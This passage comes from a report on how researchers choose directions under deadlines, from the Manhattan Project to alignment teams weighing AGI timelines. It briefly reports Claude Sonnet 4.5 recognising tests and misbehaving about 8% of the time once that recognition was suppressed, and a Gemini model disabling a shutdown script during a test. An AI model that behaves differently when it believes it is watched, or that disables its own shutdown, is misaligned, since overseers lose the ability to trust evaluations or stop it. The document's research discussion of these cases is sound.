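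A close deadline may make a problem urgent, but it also leaves less time to make up for the effort of learning about it. If each unit were worth four times as much, switching would be worthwhile even in the first year. Otherwise, someone with little time does better to look for the part of the urgent problem closest to what they already know.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of wide exploration under a deadline. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) used histories of the project to study how its leaders managed several approaches at once.

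Physicists already understood the basic principles of nuclear fission, but almost nobody knew how to put them into practice. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the fissile material needed for a bomb. They answered that they were probably right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

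Earlier that year, there had been five candidate methods for producing the material. Three separated the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and two made plutonium in a reactor. All five looked equally promising. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, thought unforeseeable delays might put one method six months or a year behind another, so dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The government kept all five going and started on production plants before the research was finished. By the spring of 1943 researchers had begun to abandon the weaker methods, and soon only three were left.

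The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, also pursued several designs at once, but it put most of its effort into a "gun" that would fire one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had been made differently. By July the scientists were sure that in a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. Uranium separation was also badly behind schedule, so the project had no design that could use its plutonium and not enough uranium for the gun design.

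Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, moved most of its staff to implosion within two weeks. This was itself a major change of direction, because implosion was largely a problem in hydrodynamics and many of the staff were nuclear physicists. In case the measurements were wrong, Oppenheimer also planned to keep the plutonium gun work ready to restart for the next month, with no more than a month lost.

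On the uranium side, Groves brought back thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had discarded at the start, and gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of a naval pilot plant. The project then stopped treating the separation methods as rivals. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and an electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Lenfle believes that this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb.

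Economists who model parallel projects usually assume that the manager eventually chooses one option from a fixed list. Groves and Oppenheimer also added an option halfway through, combined several and moved people between them. A backup can therefore be worth more than the models suggest, though only if its output is compatible with the rest. The separation plants could be chained together because they all produced uranium-235, at different concentrations, but the gun and implosion designs could not be combined.

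All this was possible because the project had almost unlimited support from the government. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Groves held that time mattered more than money, and that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both. No university department can match that support. However, the backup that saved the plutonium bomb had needed only a small group until the crisis. A laboratory of 20 people could similarly keep two of them on a second approach.

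The deadline turned out to be wrong, since Germany never came close to building a bomb and surrendered two months before the first American test. The leaders may well have been right to hurry, given the evidence they had in 1942. Their success shows that people can explore widely when they believe a deadline is near, but it doesn't show how much to trust such a belief.

### Working with the science at hand

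The fission work began inside the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran most of America's civilian war research. According to *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), OSRD started as a committee of eight people in 1940 and eventually spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. It focused on applied problems and mostly relied on existing basic science because there was no time to wait for more. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

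Gross and Sampat compare four of its programmes. Penicillin appears twice below because the agency supported two ways of making it:

| Programme | Known at the start | What researchers tried | Result by the end of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | How to send and receive radio waves | One large laboratory, with some work contracted out | Over 100 systems developed |
| Fission | That splitting uranium releases energy and neutrons | Five ways to make fissile material | Two working bomb designs |
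| Natural penicillin | That a mould produces it, and how to purify it | Many firms improving production | Nearly 650 billion units a month |
| Synthetic penicillin | What it does, but not its structure | Nine firms, two universities and a government department | No usable method |
| Malaria drugs | That quinine and atabrine work | Over 14,000 compounds tested in animals | Atabrine in wide use |

Gross and Sampat, like Nelson, see uncertainty about the solution as a reason to try several approaches. Nobody knew which separation method or malaria drug would work, whereas the radar researchers knew the principles and could refine the technology mostly in one place.

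The malaria programme searched more widely than any of the others, but its best discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war and transformed malaria treatment only afterwards. Soldiers took atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. They disliked its side effects, and researchers had to work out what dose to give and whether the American version was pure enough. Once they had shown in 1943 that it was safe and effective, the army enforced its use, and malaria cases fell sharply the next year. The programme met its deadline by improving a known drug rather than by finding a new one. The search was still good insurance, because in 1942 atabrine might yet have proved unusable.

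The effort to synthesise penicillin is a rare example of a failed crash programme that historians have studied. The agency's medical leaders expected synthesis to be cheaper and easier than growing mould on a huge scale, and some scientists promised results within months. But chemists did not know the molecule's structure, and according to Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021), they were greatly hampered by the difficulty of working out its central ring. They did not complete a synthesis until 1957. The British and American teams also shared too little information and had too little natural penicillin for experiments.

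Soldiers still got penicillin when the attempt to synthesize it failed, because firms had learned to grow it in bulk. But the attempt may have delayed supplies, since some firms reportedly hesitated to build plants for natural penicillin when a synthetic version might make those plants worthless. A second approach can slow down the first if the people working on the first have to invest their own money. However, chemists used what they had learned from the attempt to develop important new penicillins in the 1950s.

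The agency also had to get people to switch. By October 1941 its work involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. Most research took place at the scientists' own universities and firms, which reduced the disruption. A Harvard laboratory that worked on jamming enemy radar retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians. Contracts often ran for only six months, which in Manso's theory should discourage exploration. But the agency let scientists choose their methods and led them to expect an extension if the work was going well. Many of them also had relatives in the fighting, which motivated them in a way that a grant could not.

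In 1940 at least two of the agency's leaders doubted that it was wise to put scarce talent into uranium research when other military problems were more pressing. They settled the matter by asking physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research to review it. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, treat this kind of disruption to other research as one of four main trade-offs in a crisis.

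Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, call the vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed the most successful part of the American pandemic response, and note that it was explicitly modelled on the Manhattan Project. It backed several vaccines at once, some of which used mRNA methods that scientists had been developing for decades. Gross and Sampat think that dozens of other pandemic problems might have benefited from a similar coordinated effort but did not get one. During the war, by contrast, OSRD had pursued many urgent problems at the same time.

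### Something new in 72 hours

Hackathons, where small teams try to build something within a few days, have much lower stakes than crash programmes but are easier to observe. In *Minimal and Adaptive Coordination*, Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson (2018) followed 13 teams at two hackathons. Each team had 72 hours to build a device for people with disabilities. Most members had never met before, and the teams had 3D printers and other tools but no set procedure.

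Seven teams used the methods they knew from ordinary projects, compressed into three days. They planned the stages and divided up the work. According to *What makes hackathons work* (Kelman, 2021), they also fixed some of the product's features and measurements in advance. None of them produced a working device. Their plans had no slack, and they had to redo them whenever something went wrong.

The other six teams assumed that such a short project would need a different way of working. Three kept coordination to a minimum throughout, mostly working in pairs, and ended up with devices that worked in part but were not well integrated. The remaining three started the same way but added short, unplanned check-ins as problems came up. They built complete products, which Stover's *Creative Problem-Solving Can Emerge from New Ways of Working* lists as a motor for a manual wheelchair, a remote control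 for an oxygen backpack and a device held in the mouth for grasping objects.

If the way of working had made no difference, a split this clean between six successes and seven failures would occur by chance about once in 1,700 times. But the teams chose how to work, and those with the hardest devices may have planned more because they expected problems. The researchers may also have classified the teams' methods knowing which teams had succeeded. The result is also more about planning than exploration, since a team that planned too much did not necessarily consider fewer ideas.

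Meetings may also affect novelty. In *Iterative Coordination and Innovation*, Andy Wu reports a hackathon field study and a laboratory experiment in which frequent meetings to coordinate and reset priorities made the products more valuable and better integrated, but less novel. A team in a hurry might therefore meet rarely while looking for an idea and more often once it has to fit the parts together. The three most successful teams did roughly this.

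Los Alamos was much larger, but it too was reorganised as problems appeared, and Groves soon gave up on the project's first timetable. Staff also heard about one another's work at a weekly meeting, which probably made it easier to move them from one approach to another.

### The crash programmes nobody remembers

The successful programmes had much in common. Everyone could tell what would count as success, such as an explosion or a wheelchair that moved. The programmes had plenty of money or equipment for the task, and they could build on existing basic science or technology. Several teams or firms also worked in parallel, except in radar, where this was less necessary.

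This approach may work less often than published histories suggest, because people rarely write about crash programmes that failed. Suppose governments start 20 such programmes and four succeed. If historians study all four successes but only two of the 16 failures, readers will see four successes in six cases and conclude that crash programmes usually work. Gross and Sampat chose four important programmes from an agency that grew to more than 30 divisions, and they rely heavily on accounts by its officials and official historian. Even the failed effort to make synthetic penicillin is well known partly because it took place alongside a famous success.

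The forgotten programmes may also have had clear goals, generous budgets and parallel teams. The synthetic penicillin programme had a clear goal, parallel teams and skilled chemists, but it lacked knowledge of the molecule's structure and enough penicillin to determine it. One case can't prove that crash programmes usually fail because of missing science, but it suggests asking, before joining one, whether people already understand the problem well enough to list the approaches worth trying. If they don't, the most urgent work may be the basic research that a crash programme normally leaves out.

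## Alignment researchers who changed direction, and the reasons they gave

Nobody has organised alignment research into a crash programme, so researchers and small teams mostly decide for themselves whether to change direction. Some have published their reasons, but usually after they had decided and often to persuade others, and they rarely mention how rushed they felt. The public cases may also be unusual. When a Google DeepMind team explained its change of direction in December 2025, one reader wrote that "most people pivot quietly".

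### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering neural networks, or working out more or less completely how they produce their behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained that it had spent the past year moving to "pragmatic" work. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work). It then looks for a related task to test on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

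One reason was disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list using a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept. The team scored the technique by how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity from a given number of entries, and improved this score without knowing how useful the improvement was. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

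The team learned more once it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers come up with unexpected ideas about what a model was doing, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team also had more interesting models to study. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had become good at recognising tests and showed no misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers had theorised about such behaviour for years but had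 seen almost none before 2025.

Finally, the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It says frequent feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away. It also gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, because it considers those cases the most important to influence. If dangerous models arrived soon, today's models would also be a better guide to them. The team acknowledges that readers who are confident in very long timelines won't share some of its urgency.

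This extra weight can change a decision even if the forecast stays the same. In the earlier example, a six-month test was worthwhile on average for a researcher whose horizon was probably 12 months but possibly 60. It would no longer be worthwhile if a month's results mattered more than about 2.2 times as much in the 12-month case as in the 60-month case. The team doesn't estimate how much more its own work matters if AGI comes early, so outsiders can't check whether its weighting justifies the change.

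Timelines seem to have been a supporting reason for the change. Poor results and better models could justify it under almost any forecast, and the team says its strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. The team also says that with a longer forecast it might have used the same methods on less urgent problems, but people can be wrong about what they would have done.

### Two weeks to explore

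The team still does curiosity-driven research but limits how long it can continue without a result. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who can't find a task that confirms their insight by then should usually move on, and should extend the limit no more than once. Elsewhere in the same post, the team describes the limit less strictly, as a check-in after which people may continue if they see progress or still have ideas. It also accepts that some work, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer.

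A limit like this doesn't necessarily reduce exploration. In a year, a researcher could run 26 two-week trials or two six-month ones. Suppose the researcher can always recognise a good direction after six months, but after two weeks only if it shows early promise. The short trials will lead to more good directions if more than one in 13 good directions shows promise within two weeks. However, this comparison counts all good directions equally, and those that take longer to show promise may be worth much more.

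Google DeepMind's team describes one project that needed more time. A small group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with a vague question about the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays when it answers users. The group tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. They could then ask whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if Lindsey's group had tried to define a task at the start.

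Two periods of two weeks make four weeks, so a strict limit could have ended Lindsey's project just before it succeeded. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting findings are likely. Most researchers have neither advantage. That is a fair reason to give groups different limits, but a researcher may not know in advance that a slow idea is valuable enough to deserve an exception.

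### Does planning for quick results discourage discovery?

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years, and "the sense of scarcity and tension that would give rise to".

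Some of the team's own examples support Ngo's point about curiosity. The Sonnet work began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. In another project, which the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studying why models make things up stumbled on internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. They found a task to confirm the insight only afterwards.

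Another example supports the team: when its members read through records of how Google's Gemini 3 Pro behaved in training, they found the work much less productive until they had a goal in mind. The disappointment with sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence than it looks, because in early 2024 the team was trying to improve a score that turned out to be hard to interpret, rather than simply following its curiosity. That is a good reason to choose better measures, but it is little evidence of what researchers achieve without any.

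Ngo's remark about scarcity and tension is harder to test because the team didn't report how rushed its members felt. They did say that Google gives them a lot of autonomy and that some pragmatic projects satisfy their wish for scientific beauty. The scarcity experiments gave little support to the idea that a shortage of time keeps people from noticing alternatives. A ten-year target might still discourage deep work, but perhaps only because people who accept the target reject slow projects.

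Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The Sonnet case fits this view, since researchers rescued an important safety test with a simple method and only a partial understanding of the model. But breakthroughs could matter more even if they are rare. If 95 of every 100 advances are incremental and worth one unit each, and the other five are breakthroughs worth 50 each, the breakthroughs provide almost three-quarters of the value.

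The team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and wants part of the field to continue it. But it argues that too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it. The team offers no count to support this, and admits it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Short AGI timelines give the team a better argument, because a breakthrough that takes eight years to become useful may be worth little if AGI arrives in three.

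Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that now worries alignment researchers. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, but that the field put this aside to improve results that were easier to measure. Both could be right, since a curious scientist can make a profound discovery that does harm.

The DeepMind team reported that curiosity can misdirect people in a milder way, by leading them to prefer elaborate techniques. The team avoided this when it investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a shutdown script during a test. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. Examining the model's internal activity would have been slower and unnecessary.

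Ngo later explained that much of the criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety, and called mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas that seem robustly good. Ngo and Shah mainly disagree about whether incremental work reliably reduces risk, a disagreement that could remain even if they agreed on the exact date of AGI. Shah thinks this work substantially reduces risk overall, while Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps or harms.

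### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for about two decades, cited lack of time when it made public communication and policy its new priority. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time". By May, it described its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

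In most of the formal models, the deadline is fixed and a person decides what to do before it arrives. MIRI instead decided to try to postpone the deadline, hoping that governments would give researchers more time. If it succeeded, slow research would become worthwhile again, so a researcher can leave such work and still think it valuable.

MIRI had other reasons too. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction, which made policy work look more promising. It had also been disappointed by its own research. In December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, one of its leaders wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

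The same update reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their median forecast for AGI was nine years, and their mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years. Nine years is not an especially short forecast, but it seemed too short because MIRI's leaders thought people understood far too little about aligning AI smarter than themselves. Someone who expected alignment to take six years could have accepted the same forecast and continued the research.

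Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Thiergart also expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. A commenter also disagreed, saying that researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to it. The commenter pointed out that Einstein, Newton and Darwin had each made sudden advances that most people did not expect.

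MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which studied the basic theory of goal-directed systems, did not change direction. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team would leave and continue its work independently, because two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. The team and the leaders may have had different forecasts or different opinions of the research, but MIRI didn't publish individual forecasts, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

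Those who didn't want to switch lost research time because of the change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process took up much of the research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant and job applications. After a little over a month without a job, Demski still had no funding but was returning to research. An organisation that changes direction because time is short should account for the months its other researchers will lose.

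### Switching without mentioning timelines

Daniel Tan announced a similar move almost a year before the DeepMind announcement, in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), but did not mention AI timelines. After six months of trying to make progress, Tan had found little of interest and thought the field was stuck. Researchers couldn't agree on what the basic units inside a model were, or how to extract them. Tan also admitted to lacking mentorship and having "mediocre research taste", but thought the biggest problem was motivation, because the technical methods felt remote from questions about what models believe and want.

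Tan planned to learn about models mainly by observing them, without relying on an existing theory of how they work. The essay likens this to testing treatments to see which ones help people, and likens mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene. Tan expected the new approach to produce results faster in many cases, which would appeal to someone with short timelines, but also to someone who had just spent six months without making progress.

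Tan's case makes it more believable that the DeepMind team would have changed direction even if it had expected to have more time, since Tan reached a similar conclusion from poor results alone. But the two cases aren't fully independent, because Tan had worked on sparse autoencoders in a training programme run by Nanda, so both researchers had seen some of the same failures.

Gretta Duleba managed MIRI's communications in 2024, when MIRI was giving up most of its technical research, but later moved into technical work. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) reports starting full-time on January 1, 2026, on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. At first Duleba did more studying than original thinking, and a few hours of explanation from the researcher John Wentworth provided about a week of material.

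### Researchers who kept a long-term direction

A few days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

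Gao also thinks the work is progressing. In 2022, researchers explained a simple model behaviour using more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this in models they train from scratch to be easier to interpret. Every existing technique also still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

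Gao doesn't discuss timelines, so the post can't show how a short forecast affects someone doing ambitious work. But it does show that a person who knows the field well can look at much the same evidence as Nanda's team and stay with ambitious work. Others want to combine the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each side of the debate gets something important right but also misses something.

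*My research agenda and work* describes a more explicit plan for short timelines. The researcher who wrote it has thought about the alignment of brainlike AI since 2004, and now tries to predict how the first transformative AI will work in enough detail to foresee how its alignment could fail. The researcher wants to find remedies that developers could realistically use "even if timelines are short and work is rushed". The prospect of short timelines has therefore affected the kind of solution the researcher looks for, but the subject has stayed much the same. Some researchers also keep to slow directions because AI could later continue the work, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests.

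### Other explanations for switching

Researchers in these cases most often blamed failed results, an explanation that doesn't require short timelines. But a person's timelines can affect what they count as failure. Someone who expects to have three years left might give up after six disappointing months that they would treat as an ordinary slow start if they expected to have 30 years. A researcher could therefore honestly blame the results without noticing that their timelines had made them less patient.

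The effects of new models are even harder to separate from those of shorter timelines, because progress in AI tends to bring both at once. GPT-4 gave MIRI's staff a reason to expect AGI sooner and also helped make the public more receptive. More capable models gave Nanda's team better things to study. If a researcher changes direction soon after a powerful model appears, the date alone doesn't show whether they were responding to a shorter timeline or a better opportunity.

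Money and jobs can also push people towards lower-risk research. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. Nanda's team denied that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. The denial may well be true, but employees would probably say the same if the pressure were real, and they might not notice a gradual influence.

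Lack of resources can also undermine a team that has set itself a deadline. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to try to solve the alignment problem in four years, but disbanded it the next year after both of the team's leaders left. According to MIRI's summary of the events, one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. An outsider who knew only that the research had stopped might wrongly conclude that the researchers had lost faith in it or decided that time was too short.

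Fashion may explain both why people entered mechanistic interpretability and why some left. Tan described joining a "bandwagon" for sparse autoencoders, and a long-standing critic of the field blamed its dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship". When people have crowded into a research direction for such reasons, it may be a healthy correction for some of them to leave.

There is less evidence that Tan or the DeepMind team followed fashion when they left. Tan wrote that the wider mood about interpretability was optimistic at the time. By August 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reported that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even though their successes were increasing quickly. This scepticism could have influenced the DeepMind team, but its doubts about sparse autoencoders came from its own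 tests. The team's public call for others to follow could start a fashion, so later moves to pragmatic work will be weaker evidence that each researcher weighed the results independently.

### Measuring the effect of timelines

None of these cases measures whether short timelines cause researchers to change direction. MIRI's poll comes closest, but the published results cover only when researchers expected AGI, not how stressed they were or how they chose their topics. The poll also covers one organisation whose leaders were unusually pessimistic, so it can't represent alignment researchers in general.

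The shorter forecasts of autumn 2026 could provide a better test. By early December, no research team seems to have announced a change of direction because of them, but some of the largest revisions were only a few weeks old, and Nanda's team had spent about a year changing direction before it published its reasons. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on November 13, Jurkovic (2026) urged people in AI safety to choose plans that could produce results within six to 12 months, and judged that most people in nontechnical roles were not doing so. If that is right, the shorter forecasts had not yet led most of them to switch to such plans.

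A survey could help by asking the same researchers every few months what they were working on, when they expected AGI and how rushed they felt. Asking only once would not show whether shorter timelines led to a change of direction or followed it, because someone who joins an urgent project may adopt their new colleagues' shorter timelines. With repeated answers, analysts could check whether forecasts usually shorten before people switch, and whether researchers who felt more rushed dropped more of their slow projects than others whose forecasts had changed by the same amount.

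## Arguments about acting on urgency

People in AI safety have long argued about how much short timelines should affect the choice of research direction. Even researchers who share a forecast can disagree about this, because they may differ on when their work would matter most.

### Where work makes the most difference

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean the impact a person can expect to have if AI arrives at a particular time. Someone choosing what to plan for should multiply the leverage of each scenario by its probability. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that AI arrives within five years and a 40% chance that it arrives later, but expects their work to do three times as much good in the later case. The later case counts for 1.2 and the earlier one for 0.6, so the researcher should plan mainly for the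 later case, even though they consider it less likely.

People who favour near-term work usually argue that it can make more difference if AI arrives soon. Few people will then have had time to work on AI safety, so each contributes a larger share. The danger may also be greater because governments and companies will have had less time to prepare. Today's researchers also have unusual influence, since many work at or with the leading AI companies, which others may overtake by 2040. Researchers can also predict more easily what AI will look like if it arrives soon.

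The argument about shares is strongest for people who are already experienced. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a charitable movement with many members in AI safety, at 10–25% a year. After eight years at those rates, the community would be two to six times its present size, and one person's share would shrink proportionally. But a student could become many times more productive in eight years, which might more than make up for the smaller share.

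Greater danger makes research more valuable only if the research can still change the outcome. Suppose a research result would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. A 50% chance of avoiding it would rise to 67%, but a 1% chance would rise only to about 2%, and a 95% chance only to about 97%. Two researchers with the same forecast of when AI will arrive can therefore have reason to plan differently. One who expects things to go well unless AI arrives unusually fast has good reason to concentrate on short timelines, while one who thinks short timelines are almost hopeless has reason to plan for longer ones.

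### Can long-term work wait?

Another argument for near-term work is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. A researcher who does near-term work now can still start a slow project in 2030 if AI is still far away, but one who starts the slow project now can't get the time back after learning in 2029 that AI is a year away. So it seems best to do near-term work first and long-term work later, if there is still time.

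Postponing a long-term project works only if the project loses little by starting late. A project that needs ten years of consecutive steps can wait four years at most if AI arrives in 14, and hiring more people may not shorten it. Forethought accepts that some long-term work would suffer from delay. For example, politicians who need to hold a junior office before an influential one have to start early, and a strong AI safety community in China would probably take a long time to build. Someone who switches in 2030 may also face a pivot penalty.

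Putting off a slow project is even riskier if the forecast keeps moving. Suppose a researcher expects AI in three years, and a year later still expects it in three, and so on every year. There will never seem to be time for a five-year project, so after ten years the researcher will have started none, although there was time to finish two. Each year's decision may have been reasonable given that year's forecast. One precaution is to write down in advance what evidence or date would be enough to start the project.

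### Forethought's estimates

Most discussions of leverage ask how much a person can reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Forethought multiplies this by a second factor that it thinks people have neglected:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The second factor matters because the future could still go badly without a takeover, for instance if a few people seized power. Two of the organisation's researchers, Mia and Will, estimated it for three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research and development. They multiplied together the chances of four favourable outcomes, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future:

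| Outcome | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different value systems can cooperate | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
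| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Mia's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of the years. Both researchers rate 2035 highest. Mia rates it 29% higher than 2027, and Will rates it 54% higher. They expect a rushed transition to make extreme concentration of power more likely, and a late one to give authoritarian governments more influence.

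If the two dates are equally likely, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The researcher would need to cut it by 2.6 to 3.1 points if 2027 is half as likely as 2035, or by 0.6 to 0.8 points if 2027 is twice as likely.

These estimates are too fragile to base a career decision on. In every scenario, Will's estimate of the chance that people with good values have power is less than a third of Mia's. Both initially thought that longer timelines would probably mean a better future, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. They consider the formula more important than the numbers, and that seems right.

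Forethought recommends that different groups focus on different timelines. For experienced researchers who can start immediately, the extra risk reduction possible on short timelines may well be large enough to justify concentrating on them. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because skilled people would be scarcer than money before the end of 2027 and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by then. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, it tentatively recommends focusing on 2045, since their work is useful only if there is no takeover, and avoiding one is more likely on longer timelines.

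The advice to researchers depends on how soon they can produce something. The end of 2027 was 23 months away when Forethought published the note in January 2026, and 13 months away by early December. A researcher who needs a year to learn a new subject can therefore no longer do much for that scenario. The advice to funders also assumes that some researchers will accept money for slower work, but they may not if they all follow the advice to experienced researchers.

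### When everyone makes the same bet

AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger case for slow work in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), arguing that some people should work on projects that would help if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. Part of the case rests on a forecast with a median of around 2075 and only a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years. Benson-Tilsen later reported holding basically the same views, but this forecast is now far from the others, including Ege Erdil's median of 2040.

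The other part of the case doesn't depend on long timelines. Benson-Tilsen points out that a field can divide its effort badly even if everyone in it holds the same correct forecast. Suppose ten funders can each make one grant. The first grant for fast work is worth 10 units, the second 9, and so on down to 1. Slow work is less likely to produce results in time, so the first slow grant is worth 6 units, the second 5, and so on. A funder who compares only the best project of each kind will choose fast work. If all ten do this, their grants are worth 55 units in total, whereas seven grants for fast work and three for slow work would have been worth 64.

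The loss comes from funders ignoring what others are funding, so they can avoid it by checking. It also disappears if the tenth fast project is nearly as good as the first. But the mistake can be hard to notice, because researchers who expect no money for slow projects stop proposing them, and funders then see few good ones and conclude that they aren't missing much.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks nobody will solve alignment within five years, which makes the short scenarios look hopeless rather than urgent. People who can't help in those scenarios would then do better to work on something that will be useful in 20 years than to worry. One suggested project is enhancing human intelligence so that more capable people can work on alignment later. A researcher who thinks five years may be enough has less reason to accept this argument, but could still accept the one about grants.

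### What kind of emergency?

Choosing near-term work doesn't require working nights and weekends. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) proposed two principles for deciding how much of normal life to give up. She wrote for people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI risk.

How much people should sacrifice for an urgent problem depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do. Skipping sleep may help someone with five hours to fix a problem, but it will harm someone with a year. A homeowner who will lose the house without a mortgage payment knows exactly what working extra hours will achieve. Someone who doesn't know which skills will matter should be slower to give up reading, friendships and hobbies, because general abilities are more likely to help than any one sacrifice.

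Salamon thought AI risk was an emergency in which nobody had an accurate picture of what to do, and relied more on this than on any forecast. The risk might peak within a couple of years or after more than 30, but in either case Salamon thought the best preparation was to build lasting abilities, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects in groups. Salamon saw some forms of urgency as useful, because an emergency can prompt people to drop pointless obligations and attempt research that might yield fresh insights instead of research that feels predictable.

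In the comments, Buck, another community member, suggested that a high rate of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. If many more people will join the field later, work done now is worth more, so such a person might do the most good by working 60 hours and leaving if they burn out.

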